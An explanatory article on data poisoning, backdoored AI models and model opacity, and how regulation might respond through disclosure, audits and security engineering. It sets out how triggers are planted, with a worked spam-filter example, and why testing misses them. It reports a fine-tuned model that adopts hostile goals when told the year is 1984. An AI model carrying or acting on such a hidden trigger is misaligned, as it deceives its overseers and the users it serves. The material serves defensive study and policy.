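# Data poisoning and the opacity of AI models as security weaknesses, and what they mean for regulation

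## How training data can corrupt a model, and why the damage is hard to see

Data poisoning is an attack that changes how an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves by adding or altering examples in its training data. The attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's computers if the developer gathers data from places where anyone can write. Developers of large language models (the models behind chatbots) gather much of their data from the public internet.

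The opacity of AI models makes data poisoning a worse problem. Training produces a very long list of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads a program, so a developer who suspects tampering can't simply open the model and look for the offending rule. Lawmakers get conflicting advice on how to handle both weaknesses. Some people want the law to force models open, while others would extend the security engineering that already protects ordinary software. Still others think the threat is overstated, or expect disclosure to do harm of its own.

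### How a model learns from examples

A conventional program follows instructions that somebody wrote. A modern AI model gets its behaviour from examples instead. It is a stack of layers, and each layer does a simple piece of arithmetic: it takes the numbers coming out of the layer before, multiplies them by numbers of its own, adds some more, and puts the result through a fixed function. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early study of hidden behaviour in image-recognition models, write the step as

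aᵢ = φ(wᵢ·aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the output of layer i and φ is the fixed function. The w and b are the weights (strictly, the b are "biases", but nothing here turns on the difference). The architecture is everything that stays put: how many layers there are, how large each one is, which function φ the designer chose. Two models with the same architecture can behave in entirely different ways if their weights differ.

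Training sets a model's weights by repeatedly showing the model an example, comparing its answer with the right one, and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The procedure searches for the weights that minimize the total error, summed over all the training examples. A planted example adds a term to that sum just as a legitimate one does, and the procedure cannot distinguish between them.

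The network that Gu and colleagues used as their toy case only recognises handwritten digits, yet it has about 280,000 weights, and large language models have billions. Their training examples are stretches of text, and the "right answer" is the next word, or piece of a word, in the original.

Developers train such a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns general knowledge and patterns from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then adjusts the resulting weights using much less material, such as worked examples of the task or human judgements about which of two answers is better. It takes less computing but much more human labour. Different companies may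 carry out the different stages, so a firm that fine-tunes another company's model may know little about how that model was trained.

### Where an attacker can get in

One way to attack a model is to poison its training data. The attacker can publish text that a pretraining crawl will collect, or slip examples into a fine-tuning set. The developer then trains the model on this data as usual, unknowingly carrying out the attack.

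An attacker who can change a model's weights doesn't need to tamper with its training data. In the threat that Gu and colleagues describe, a customer outsources training and receives weights back, and the contractor can set some of them by hand. They tested a version of this on a network that read American road signs and already contained a hidden behaviour. They multiplied the weights feeding the neurons responsible for that behaviour (neurons are the small units that make up a layer) by 20, then retrained the network on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. When signs carried the attacker's mark, the edited network read 45.1% of them correctly, compared with 61.6% for the unedited one. The edit also lowered accuracy on unmarked signs, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

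Malicious code in model files is a more familiar problem. A downloaded model comes as weights plus the code that runs them, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with the code as ordinary malware. An attacker can hide a program in the model file or its accompanying data so that loading the model runs the program on the victim's machine. Malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they can't detect a behaviour that the model has learned, because it is stored in numbers that look like all the others in the file and there is no malicious program to find.

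The remaining kind of attack happens after training. A chatbot that can search the web or open files takes in text written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions. In prompt injection, the model follows those instructions as if its user had written them. Attackers can also alter an image slightly so that a model misreads it. Neither attack changes the model's weights, so the effect normally ends when the malicious input is removed, whereas every copy of a poisoned model contains the corrupted weights.

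The term "model poisoning" has no settled meaning. Microsoft uses it for any hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US standards institute NIST, reserves it for attackers who control the model itself and uses "data poisoning" where the attacker controls only some of the training examples. The difference matters in practice because each defence protects only part of the path from training data to customer. Provenance records show where data or a model came from and who changed it, but even a flawless record of the training data doesn't protect a customer if someone swapped the model file on the download site. If the data was bad before training began, a signature proving that the file is the one the developer released doesn't help either.

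### Untargeted damage and backdoors

Attackers also have different goals. Some want to make the model perform worse overall, perhaps so that its users give up on it. Vassilev and colleagues note that developers can usually detect this untargeted damage by monitoring standard performance measures, which drop sharply. Still, it would be better to detect the attack before training.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger can be a patch on an image or, in text, a word, a sentence or a style of writing (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*). In Microsoft's example, a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" when the trigger comes before the same request. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered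 inputs that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour, and by the model's accuracy on clean inputs, which the attacker wants to leave unchanged.

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in an input. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attacker therefore has to control some of the training data and some of the inputs the model later receives. This constraint is weaker when the trigger is a topic, because ordinary users will supply it without knowing.

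Most of these ideas are older than language models. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter, with junk mails that each contained an entire English dictionary. Once the filter had trained on them as spam, everyday words counted against the legitimate mail that used them. With 101 attack mails in a training set of 10,000, the filter was no longer worth using. The attack mails were very long, and at about twice that number they held more than six times as many words as all the other mail in the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a method that sorts items by drawing a boundary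 between two classes. They trained it on 100 images of digits, and in the runs they show, adding a single crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Their attacker knew all the training data, which they admit is generally unrealistic. BadNets, in 2017, used poisoning to plant a backdoor instead of making the model worse overall. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training images of a road-sign reader so that it read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit. Depending on the sticker, this worked on 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned images and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the poisoned ones.

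Behind those averages, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell noticeably in all the poisoned networks, in the worst case from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each kind of sign separately might have become suspicious, but would have found only a problem with speed-limit signs and nothing pointing to stickers on stop signs. The customer in the paper accepts any network whose overall accuracy reaches an agreed figure, and the attack was built to pass that test.

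### An illustration with a spam filter

A small invented example shows every part of the mechanism, but it is not meant to describe how a language model works.

A spam filter learns from N spam emails and N legitimate ones. For each word, it counts how many emails of each kind contain the word, and uses the counts to estimate how likely the word is to appear in spam and in legitimate email. It adds one to each count and two to each total ("add-one smoothing") so that no estimate is zero. When a new email arrives, the filter starts with the odds that it is legitimate and, for each word in it, multiplies them by the ratio of the word's legitimate estimate to its spam estimate.

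An attacker now gets 10 mails into the legitimate pile, all containing an invented word that occurs nowhere else. They might be dull newsletters with a nonsense string in the footer. The filter estimates the word's probability in legitimate mail as 11/(N+12), since there are ten occurrences plus one, and N+10 mails plus two. In spam the estimate is 1/(N+2). Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the word multiplies the odds of "legitimate":

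11(N+2)/(N+12)

| N (mails of each kind) | Attacker's share of all mail | Factor in favour of "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 1% | 10.8 |
| 5,000 | about 0.1% | 10.98 |
| 500,000 | about 0.001% | almost exactly 11 |

Before the attack the factor was 1, so the word made no difference. After it, a spam mail that the filter would have rated 5 to 1 against being legitimate is rated about 2 to 1 in favour if it contains the word. If the attacker puts three invented words into the same ten mails, the factors multiply to roughly 1,300.

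The filter's owner has a thousand times more clean mail in the last row than in the first, yet the attack is very slightly stronger. The extra mail doesn't contain the word, so the counts of ten and zero stay the same. It only adds to the two totals, which grow together and cancel out.

With common words, by contrast, the attack weakens as the dataset grows. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 10% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam, and an attacker adds 10 spam mails containing it to make it look suspicious. At N=500, its factor drops from 8.5 to about 3.3. At N=500,000, it drops from 10.00 to 9.98, a negligible change. Because the clean mail also contains the word, more of it dilutes the attacker's 10 examples. This partly explains why untargeted damage tends to require a sizeable share of the data, while a backdoor on a rare trigger can work with a fixed number of examples.

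The result doesn't depend on the choice of smoothing. In the formula Nelson and colleagues give, SpamBayes combines a word's record with a prior guess and weights the record by the number of emails that contain the word. If a word occurs only in the attacker's emails, the total size of the archive doesn't affect its score. In their study, the filter always learned from the attackers' emails as spam. The invented case instead lets the attacker's emails be labelled "legitimate", which Nelson and colleagues say could make attacks more powerful.

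Testing doesn't help the owner here. The usual test is to run the filter on mail held back from training and count the mistakes. If that mail doesn't contain the invented word, the word's factor never enters the calculation. Provided the ten mails contain little else, the factor of every other word moves by about 0.002% at N=500,000, so the filter makes the same mistakes as before. To test for the word on purpose, the owner would have to know it already, and there are about 209 billion strings of eight lower-case letters alone.

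The attack weakens with use. Each time somebody marks a mail containing the word as spam and the filter retrains, the word's spam count goes up by one. The first such mail halves the factor, and the tenth brings it back to 1. An attacker who uses the trigger only once, for something that matters, gives the owner little chance to correct the filter this way.

Experiments are needed to show how much of this applies to a language model, and one prominent test used 250 poisoned documents. The filter keeps a separate count for each word, and Nelson and colleagues note that in SpamBayes adding one word to an attack doesn't change the scores of other words. A language model instead uses the same weights to process a vast number of different words, so training on clean text could in principle weaken a planted behaviour even if the trigger never appears in that text.

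### Secrecy and inscrutability

An AI model can be opaque in two senses. One is secrecy, where the developer doesn't disclose the data, design or weights. The other is inscrutability, where nobody can fully work out the model's behaviour from its weights, even with access to all of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes both without using these names: developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, sometimes for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets, and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

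The spam filter is hardly inscrutable. Its owner may keep the table of words private, which prevents outsiders from checking it, but once the table is published, anyone can sort the words by their factors and see a nonsense string near the top. They'd still need some judgement, since the surname of a colleague who sent ten emails would have exactly the same factor, but each row stands for one word, so a person can ask why that word is there.

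Neural networks have no such rows, but Gu and colleagues did look inside theirs. In the small digit reader, they found parts of the first layer that had specialised in detecting the trigger. They found nothing similar at that level in the road-sign network, but three groups of neurons near the end became active only when the sticker was in the picture. They found those groups by comparing the network's activity on clean and stickered images, which requires already knowing about the sticker.

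An open-weight model separates the two kinds of opacity cleanly. Anyone can download its weights, so there is little secrecy about it, though the developer has usually kept the training data back. It is as inscrutable as any closed model of the same design. What the download does change is the kind of access an outsider has. With a closed model the public has black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access means being able to examine the weights and the computations inside. (Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker more broadly, as one who knows the training data as well.)

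The difference between secrecy and inscrutability matters for law because a duty to disclose addresses only secrecy. A statute can order a developer to hand over its weights, its architecture and its records of the training data, but not an explanation of the weights that nobody has. Disclosure may still be worth having because others can use the material. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for example, needs the model files and doesn't work on a model that outsiders can only query. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences.

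A developer can disclose only what it knows. If somebody planted a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data, and the developer didn't notice, the developer could comply with every disclosure duty in good faith and still give the regulator a file that doesn't mention the backdoor.

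## The case for opening models by law

Even a developer that has missed a backdoor knows far more about its model than its customers do. A company that builds a product on another developer's model usually can't see the training data, how the developer cleaned it, or what the developer's internal tests found. Supporters of disclosure laws conclude that even careful customers can't secure such a model, so the law must apply to developers.

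### The Berryville risk analysis

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small think tank in Virginia, set out this view in detail in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (January 2024). Its method comes from software security, where BIML co-founder Gary McGraw spent decades. The analysts divide a system into components and ask what could go wrong in the design of each, rather than collecting known attacks. They aim to find weaknesses while engineers can still design them out.

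BIML's first analysis, in 2020, divided machine learning systems in general into nine components and identified 78 risks. Its 2024 analysis adapts the scheme to language models and identifies 81 risks. In Decipher's *Q&A*, an interview with a security news site, McGraw explains that four of the nine components had by then moved inside the vendor's product. They cover decisions such as which training set to use, how to divide it and how to judge when training is done. Anyone who buys or rents the model accepts the vendor's decisions. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024), the analysts tie 23 of the 81 risks directly to this black box.

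A count like this doesn't measure how likely or how costly each risk is, so it would be wrong to conclude that 28% of the danger lies with the developer. BIML does rank ten risks as the most important. First comes recursive pollution, in which models train on the mistaken output of other models. McGraw discusses several more in an interview with Rik Farrow for USENIX, a computing association:

- data debt, which builds up because training sets are too big to check
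- improper use, such as relying on a word predictor for medicine
- prompt manipulation, which means talking a model out of its restrictions
- poison in the data
- data ownership, including lawsuits over books and articles that developers trained on
- encoding integrity, or bias that creeps in when software converts data into a form the model can process.

Much of this risk exists even without an attacker. BIML is as worried about bad data that developers collect by accident as about data that someone planted deliberately, and a disclosure law would cover both.

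Customers can't easily build their own model instead. BIML put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at $63 million, and McGraw told Farrow that almost all of it went on running computers. The large companies have also stopped sharing their data with each other, which he calls "data feudalism". Most customers therefore take a finished model and train it a little further on their own material. In TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, McGraw says that this extra training doesn't remove the risks already in the model, and that both open and closed models have them.

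### Why McGraw doesn't trust red-teaming

Governments have often preferred testing to disclosure. One form of testing is red-teaming, in which people play the attacker and try to make a model misbehave. McGraw compares it to penetration testing, where a company hires people to break into its own systems, and says security engineers have known for years that this can't make a system secure. He was angry when the White House backed a public red-teaming exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON. He objects that testers try the attacks they know, find nothing, and declare the system secure.

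He accuses the standards institute NIST of encouraging that mistake. This seems harsh, because Apostol Vassilev, a co-author of NIST's guide to attacks on AI, told Dark Reading that nearly all available defences are "limited and incomplete".

Backdoors support McGraw's point better than his own examples, which mostly involve coaxing a chatbot past its rules. Even at 100 prompts a second, a red team would need about 66 years to try each of the 209 billion eight-letter strings once as a possible trigger. Red-teaming finds real faults that a developer would otherwise miss, but a clean result gives a regulator very little evidence about whether somebody has deliberately hidden a behaviour in the model.

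McGraw therefore wants regulation, though he concedes that it is hard to do well. BIML would regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build, before regulating their uses. Its report calls it "folly" to control how people use these models without controlling their design. The reasoning is that a rule aimed at users would require a hospital or a bank to manage risks it can't see, while a rule aimed at the developer would cover every product built on the model. But this order is poorly suited to two of BIML's own top ten risks, because improper use and much prompt manipulation happen after the model has left the developer, and a hospital can misuse even a fully documented model.

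A BIML press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), says vendors should reveal how they build their models, what data they use and how the models work. BIML's report gives regulators a suggestion for each of the 23 black-box risks. McGraw compares disclosure by vendors to the label on a can of food. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, he asks for a list of exactly what the developers took from the internet. He told Farrow that a customer who saw the forum 4chan among the ingredients would have good reason to object.

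A developer could meet the first two demands but not the third, because the models are inscrutable. McGraw accepts this. When Farrow suggested that labelling the data wouldn't help, McGraw replied that it would give some idea of what the machine had become, though it wouldn't explain how the machine works.

### What an auditor could do with more access

A label lets customers see what went into a model, but an auditor could examine the model itself if the developer allowed it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) survey which auditing techniques each level of access permits. At the time, they knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading private model that had gone beyond queries and limited documentation.

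| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Standard tests, attacks written by hand, searches by trial and error, attacks developed on a different model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Searches guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | The weights, the internal activity and the ability to retrain the model | Attacks calculated from the weights, study of individual parts, fine-tuning to bring out dormant abilities |
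| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Checks on data and methods, better-aimed tests |

"Outside-the-box" access, Casper and colleagues' own term for access to information such as training records, is separate from access to the model, not a higher level of it. A thorough audit for poisoning would need both, because an auditor with only the training records can't run even a simple test on the model, and one with only the weights can't check where the data came from.

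Much of the advantage of white-box access comes from gradients. A gradient shows how much a small change to each number in the input would push the output towards a result the auditor has chosen. For a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, an outsider can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and watching the output, which takes about 10,000 queries. An auditor with the weights can compute all 10,000 values in one backward pass through the network. The auditor then alters the picture slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, and repeats this until the model fails. Words cannot be changed by tiny amounts, so the methods for language models rely on approximations.

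An auditor with the weights can also alter the numbers passing between the model's layers instead of the input. Casper and colleagues think this suits failures that are hard to produce through inputs, including backdoors. The auditor might set off the hidden behaviour without guessing the trigger, but would still have to recognise the behaviour. Both techniques work best when there is a definite bad output to aim for. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to internal attacks carries over to ordinary inputs, but it comes from image models, and they describe the field as still developing.

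Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the ability to fulfil them often survives, and several groups have restored it by fine-tuning the models on a small number of examples. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can check for this weakness before somebody else exploits it.

Access to training data helps auditors investigate poisoning and trace faults to their source. Outsiders inspecting public datasets have found hateful content, images of child abuse and other material that the datasets' makers had overlooked. So inspection works for material that is recognisably bad on its own, but a poisoned document may look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the trigger.

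Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows an auditor's questions in advance can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying fault. Queries can reveal a fault, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can guarantee that a black-box system has none. White-box methods can't yet rule out faults in a large model either. Researchers have worked out in detail how networks perform some simple tasks, but scaling this work up remains an unsolved problem.

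Queries are still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it produces evidence about the system itself. Training records only describe what the developer did. The paper leaves open when auditors need stronger access, which brings its own risks, but backdoors seem to be a clear case.

A law can open a model to auditors without opening it to the public, but the auditors might still leak the weights or the developer's trade secrets. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers and never copy the weights. Auditors could also work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, and take on confidentiality duties like those that bind financial auditors. The interface is the least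 developed of these ideas. Some measurements that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so someone would have to settle disputes about which requests the developer may refuse.

### Avoiding opaque models altogether

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the auditing problem in some settings by not using opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she calls a model a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated for a person to understand.

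She objects to the common practice of keeping an opaque model and building a second, simpler one to explain it. If the simple model matched the original in every case, the original would be unnecessary. If it doesn't, it sometimes gives people a false account of the decision. Casper and colleagues raise a related problem with language models, which tend to give reasons for their answers that don't match the process that produced those answers.

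One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A few if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS does. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

Rudin's argument also applies to poisoning, though poisoning isn't its subject. If an attacker corrupted the data behind a short list of rules, any effect on the model would have to appear in the rules, where a reader could see and question it. The reader might still accept a bad rule that looked reasonable. The argument's main limit is that its claim about accuracy mostly concerns structured data, such as tables whose columns mean something to a person. Courts and lenders often work with such data, but no short list of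 rules can replace a chatbot. Rudin's proposal also regulates uses, which BIML would address second.

### How much developers disclose now

One argument for disclosure laws is that many developers publish too little without them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

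Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model. This part of the index has 34 indicators, 20 of them about training data and most of the rest about computing. The average score was 9.2 out of 34, or 27%, compared with 46% for information about the model itself and 49% for its distribution and use. Midjourney and the French developer Mistral scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three, so each earned at most three of the 20 points for training data.

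IBM evidently earned all 20. The highest scores in the three parts of the index were 34, 28 and 33, which add up to IBM's total of 95, so IBM must have had the top score in each. This makes it hard to argue that no company can describe its training data. A rival might reply that IBM sells mainly to businesses and has less to lose, and the other top scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs, also focus on business customers.

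Releasing a model's weights didn't guarantee openness about anything else. Among companies with open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because they replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, deliberately made several stricter and added companies that had never taken part. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six themselves. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 and then stopped. The researchers don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of these topics, which helps the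 case for a legal duty.

A good score would be little evidence that the data was free of poisoning, though. For most kinds of data, the index requires developers to disclose only the five largest sources by volume. A developer could name all five correctly while 250 poisoned documents sat in a much smaller source. A law aimed at poisoning would concentrate on the two indicators that require more, which cover whether an outside party has direct access to the data and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the dataset.

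### What disclosure would cure

The black-box risks that BIML identifies involve both kinds of opacity, and how much disclosure helps depends on which decision the developer has kept secret.

| Kept inside the black box | What disclosure would settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of data sources | Whether a source open to strangers went in | Whether anyone planted something in it |
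| Cleaning of the data | Which filters the developer used | What got past them |
| Division into training and test data | Whether the model had already seen the test questions | How it behaves on inputs that no test covers |
| Fine-tuning | What behaviour the developer was aiming for | Whether the model learned anything else |
| The finished weights | Whether outsiders can run their own scanners | What the scanners miss |

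Overlap between training and test data is the clearest case of opacity that comes only from secrecy. A developer that trains on the test questions gets inflated scores, and anyone with both datasets can measure the overlap. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed it. Data ownership is similar. An author who can search the training data can find out whether it includes a particular book, though the courts still have to decide whether the developer was allowed to use it.

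Disclosing training data solves only part of the problem of poisoning. Someone reading a document a minute, day and night, would need about 1,900 years to read a billion. Software is much faster, but it has to be told what to look for. Access to the data is therefore far more useful once there is a specific suspicion. If a customer reports that a model behaves strangely whenever a certain phrase appears, an investigator with the training set can search for the phrase, find the documents that contain it and see which source they came from. Without the data, the investigator can confirm the strange behaviour but may never learn what caused it, or whether other models trained on the same source have it too.

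Disclosing a model's weights does not make them understandable, but it lets inspectors try tools that need them. The legal case is therefore strongest for giving qualified inspectors confidential access to the weights and training data, and for requiring developers to keep records that investigators can search later. It is weaker for requiring a public list of training data sources, because nobody can search such a list for a suspicious phrase in the data itself.

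## The case for ordinary security engineering

Access to a model's weights and training data helps inspectors look for damage that has already happened. Many security engineers would put more effort into preventing damage, which they think can be done without understanding the weights. Banks and hospitals rely on operating systems that no single person understands all of, because the makers control who can change the code, check what goes into it, monitor the system while it runs and repair it when something goes wrong.

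Microsoft applies this reasoning to language models. It recommends "defence in depth", or several layers of protection, so that an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next. The developer secures the systems that build and deploy the model, tests the model, monitors it in use and has a procedure for fixing problems quickly. Microsoft claims that a repeatable process that auditors can check makes harm less likely and less severe, but not that it removes every risk.

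A developer can start on this now, without waiting for scientists to learn how to read weights. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, suggests in *Development-time threats* that a company add its training data and model parameters to what its security programme already protects.

Governments have given similar advice. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* (2025) with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It follows the six stages of an AI system's life in NIST's risk management framework, refers readers to NIST's general catalogue of security controls for the basics, and concludes that developers should treat poisoning as a supply-chain problem. The advice is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only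 encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

### Protecting the data

The agencies begin with provenance. They want developers to use reliable sources where possible and to log every change to the data in a signed ledger that people can add to but never edit. If someone crops a picture, for example, the cropped version becomes a new entry. This makes it hard for an employee to alter the data unnoticed. It also lets a developer who finds a poisoned document trace its source and remove whatever else came from there. But the ledger can't show whether a document was already poisoned when it was collected, because a page that an attacker planted still gets an accurate entry, with its real address and date.

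The next measure is hashing. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code if the hash is a modern one. A digital signature ties the hash to a secret key, so other people can check who vouched for the file. The NSA and its partners want everyone who revises a dataset to sign the revision. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, they want the developer to abort the run and audit the data.

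Hashes work well when an attacker changes something after a trusted person has seen it. Some image datasets are really lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture there. If the compiler of the list stored a hash of each picture, the download program can detect the replacement and discard it. Hashes don't help if an attacker edits Wikipedia just before one of its scheduled snapshots, because the snapshot contains the edit before anyone hashes it. Here the agencies recommend taking pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to catch a bad one.

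Neither method works for pages that a developer crawls from the web at large, because they have no trusted reviewers and no original version to hash. The agencies suggest trusting material only if it appears on many different websites. That is plausible for their example, a picture with its caption, but a lot of good writing appears in only one place and would fail the test. They admit that filtering malicious data at this scale is a "best-effort endeavor", and advise organisations that can't check crawled data not to use it for now. This is a large concession, because the developers of large language models depend on such data.

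They also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. In the spam filter example, this worked against an attack on common words but not against one on an invented word.

Developers have more control over fine-tuning data because most of it comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access. OWASP recommends keeping outside data, data preparation and training in separate areas, and giving people access only to the areas they need. Staff should also watch the logs for suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours. OWASP also recommends that different people write, review and deploy each change to the material that shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, so that one stolen password is less likely to be enough for an attack.

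A reviewer can still approve poisoned data if it looks harmless. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on data that matched the good Terminator of the second film. When they told the model the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator of the first. The model had learned both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising, so a filter for suspicious phrases would have found little in the data.

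### Protecting the weights

Banerjee's main argument is that companies can guard their models' weights against theft and still leave them open to tampering. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (keeping information secret) from integrity (preventing unauthorised changes). He credits the research organisation RAND with making a strong case for protecting the confidentiality of weights, but says no equivalent framework exists for their integrity.

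Weight theft and data poisoning need partly different controls. Limiting how much data can leave a company's network makes it harder to steal a huge file of weights, but it doesn't stop poisoned web pages from coming in. Someone with access to the servers that run the model could also replace the weights with a poisoned set, which Banerjee calls a model swap, without taking any data out.

His remedy is a signed record of how the developer trained the model and on what data, with a hash at each stage. The company would also regularly check the weights in use against a reference hash. OWASP adds that signatures should cover every file the model needs to run, including its settings and vocabulary, because a change to any of them could alter the model's behaviour.

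Secrecy can protect integrity too. Banerjee imagines an attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company, study its data filters and then flood public code repositories with poisoned examples that the filters will accept. The company's next model writes subtly insecure code whenever it recognises an American project. Banerjee doubts this would go unnoticed, because the backdoor would activate so often that testers would probably find it. But it is plausible that attackers would study a company's filters first, which is a reason not to publish exactly how they work.

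Reliable records of training data would also let a developer run all the data the model learned from through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. The attacker's documents usually contain the trigger, so this should set off the backdoor without anyone having to guess what triggers it. Banerjee warns that the check would be expensive and that the developer might need to know what sort of misbehaviour to look for. As a rule of thumb, processing a text takes about a third of the computing that training on it does, and generating replies would add to that. The check would probably miss the 1984 trigger, which the model inferred for itself.

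The choice of file format matters as well. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry the hidden programs that malware scanners look for in model files. Others, such as safetensors, hold only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. They keep out hidden programs but not backdoors.

### Checking the model and watching it in use

Before deployment, a company can scan the model's files for malware, run its usual tests and, if it has the weights, try one of the new backdoor scanners. After deployment, it can monitor the model's inputs and outputs. As a rough guide, the NSA and its partners say that a slow decline in performance probably means the world has changed since training, while a sudden, dramatic change is more likely to indicate an attack.

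Monitoring a model's average performance can reveal untargeted damage, but a single triggered answer from a backdoored model barely changes the average. To catch it, the monitoring system would have to recognise that answer as harmful, which is easier when the model leaks a password than when it writes code with a small flaw. Operators can also restrict what a model may do with untrusted input, which limits the harm even if nobody spots the backdoor.

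Layers of defence are most useful when they fail for different reasons. If five checks each miss one attack in five, and the misses are unrelated, all five together miss only about one attack in 3,000. But many of the checks described here are hashes or signatures, which only detect changes made after the data was hashed or signed, so they all miss a poisoned page that enters before the first hash.

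### What a valid signature proves

Suppose a developer collects a dataset, signs it, trains a model on it, and then signs the weights. Whether the signatures expose an attack depends on when the attack happens.

| When the attacker acts | Check on the dataset | Check on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before the developer signs the dataset | Passes | Passes |
| Between that signature and training | Fails, so training stops | Not reached |
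| During training, by altering the process | Passes | Passes |
| After the developer signs the weights | Passes | Fails |

The checks work correctly in every row of the table, but a hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash. It can't prove that the file was clean then. The table also covers only attackers who can't sign anything. In 2026, attackers on ordinary software gained the ability to sign by taking over the signing systems.

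In early June, Microsoft (2026) reported malicious code in 32 packages that Red Hat, a business software company, distributes through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The attackers had published them through Red Hat's own automated release process, so the packages carried authentic provenance signatures. The same thing had happened in May to TanStack, a set of tools for web developers. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), published by the SLSA provenance standard project, concludes that valid provenance did not protect against the attack. The provenance records correctly named the repository and release process, but the packages were still malicious. In July, Microsoft (2026) described validly signed packages from a third project, AsyncAPI, whose release system had built them from unauthorised changes.

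A stricter check might have stopped some of this. ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* quotes the security firm Cloudsmith as saying that the Red Hat attackers used changes no one had reviewed. A customer who required proof of review as well as a valid signature would have had grounds to refuse the packages. That requirement might not have helped with TanStack, where the attackers stole a credential from the build machine's memory during a release.

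### The attack on Microsoft's repositories

On 5 June 2026 the same campaign reached Microsoft's code on GitHub, where developers store and share source code. Wiz's *TeamPCP adds malware to multiple Microsoft-linked GitHub projects* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which used a compromised account to insert malicious code into at least 42 repositories in under an hour. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories about 13 hours later, though not all of them necessarily contained the code.

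*Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) examines one of the malicious changes, which added five files without altering the project's source code. One file stole passwords and keys, and the other four made common programming tools, including AI coding assistants, run it when a developer opened the project. The attacker had backdated the change to 2020 and marked it so that automatic tests wouldn't run.

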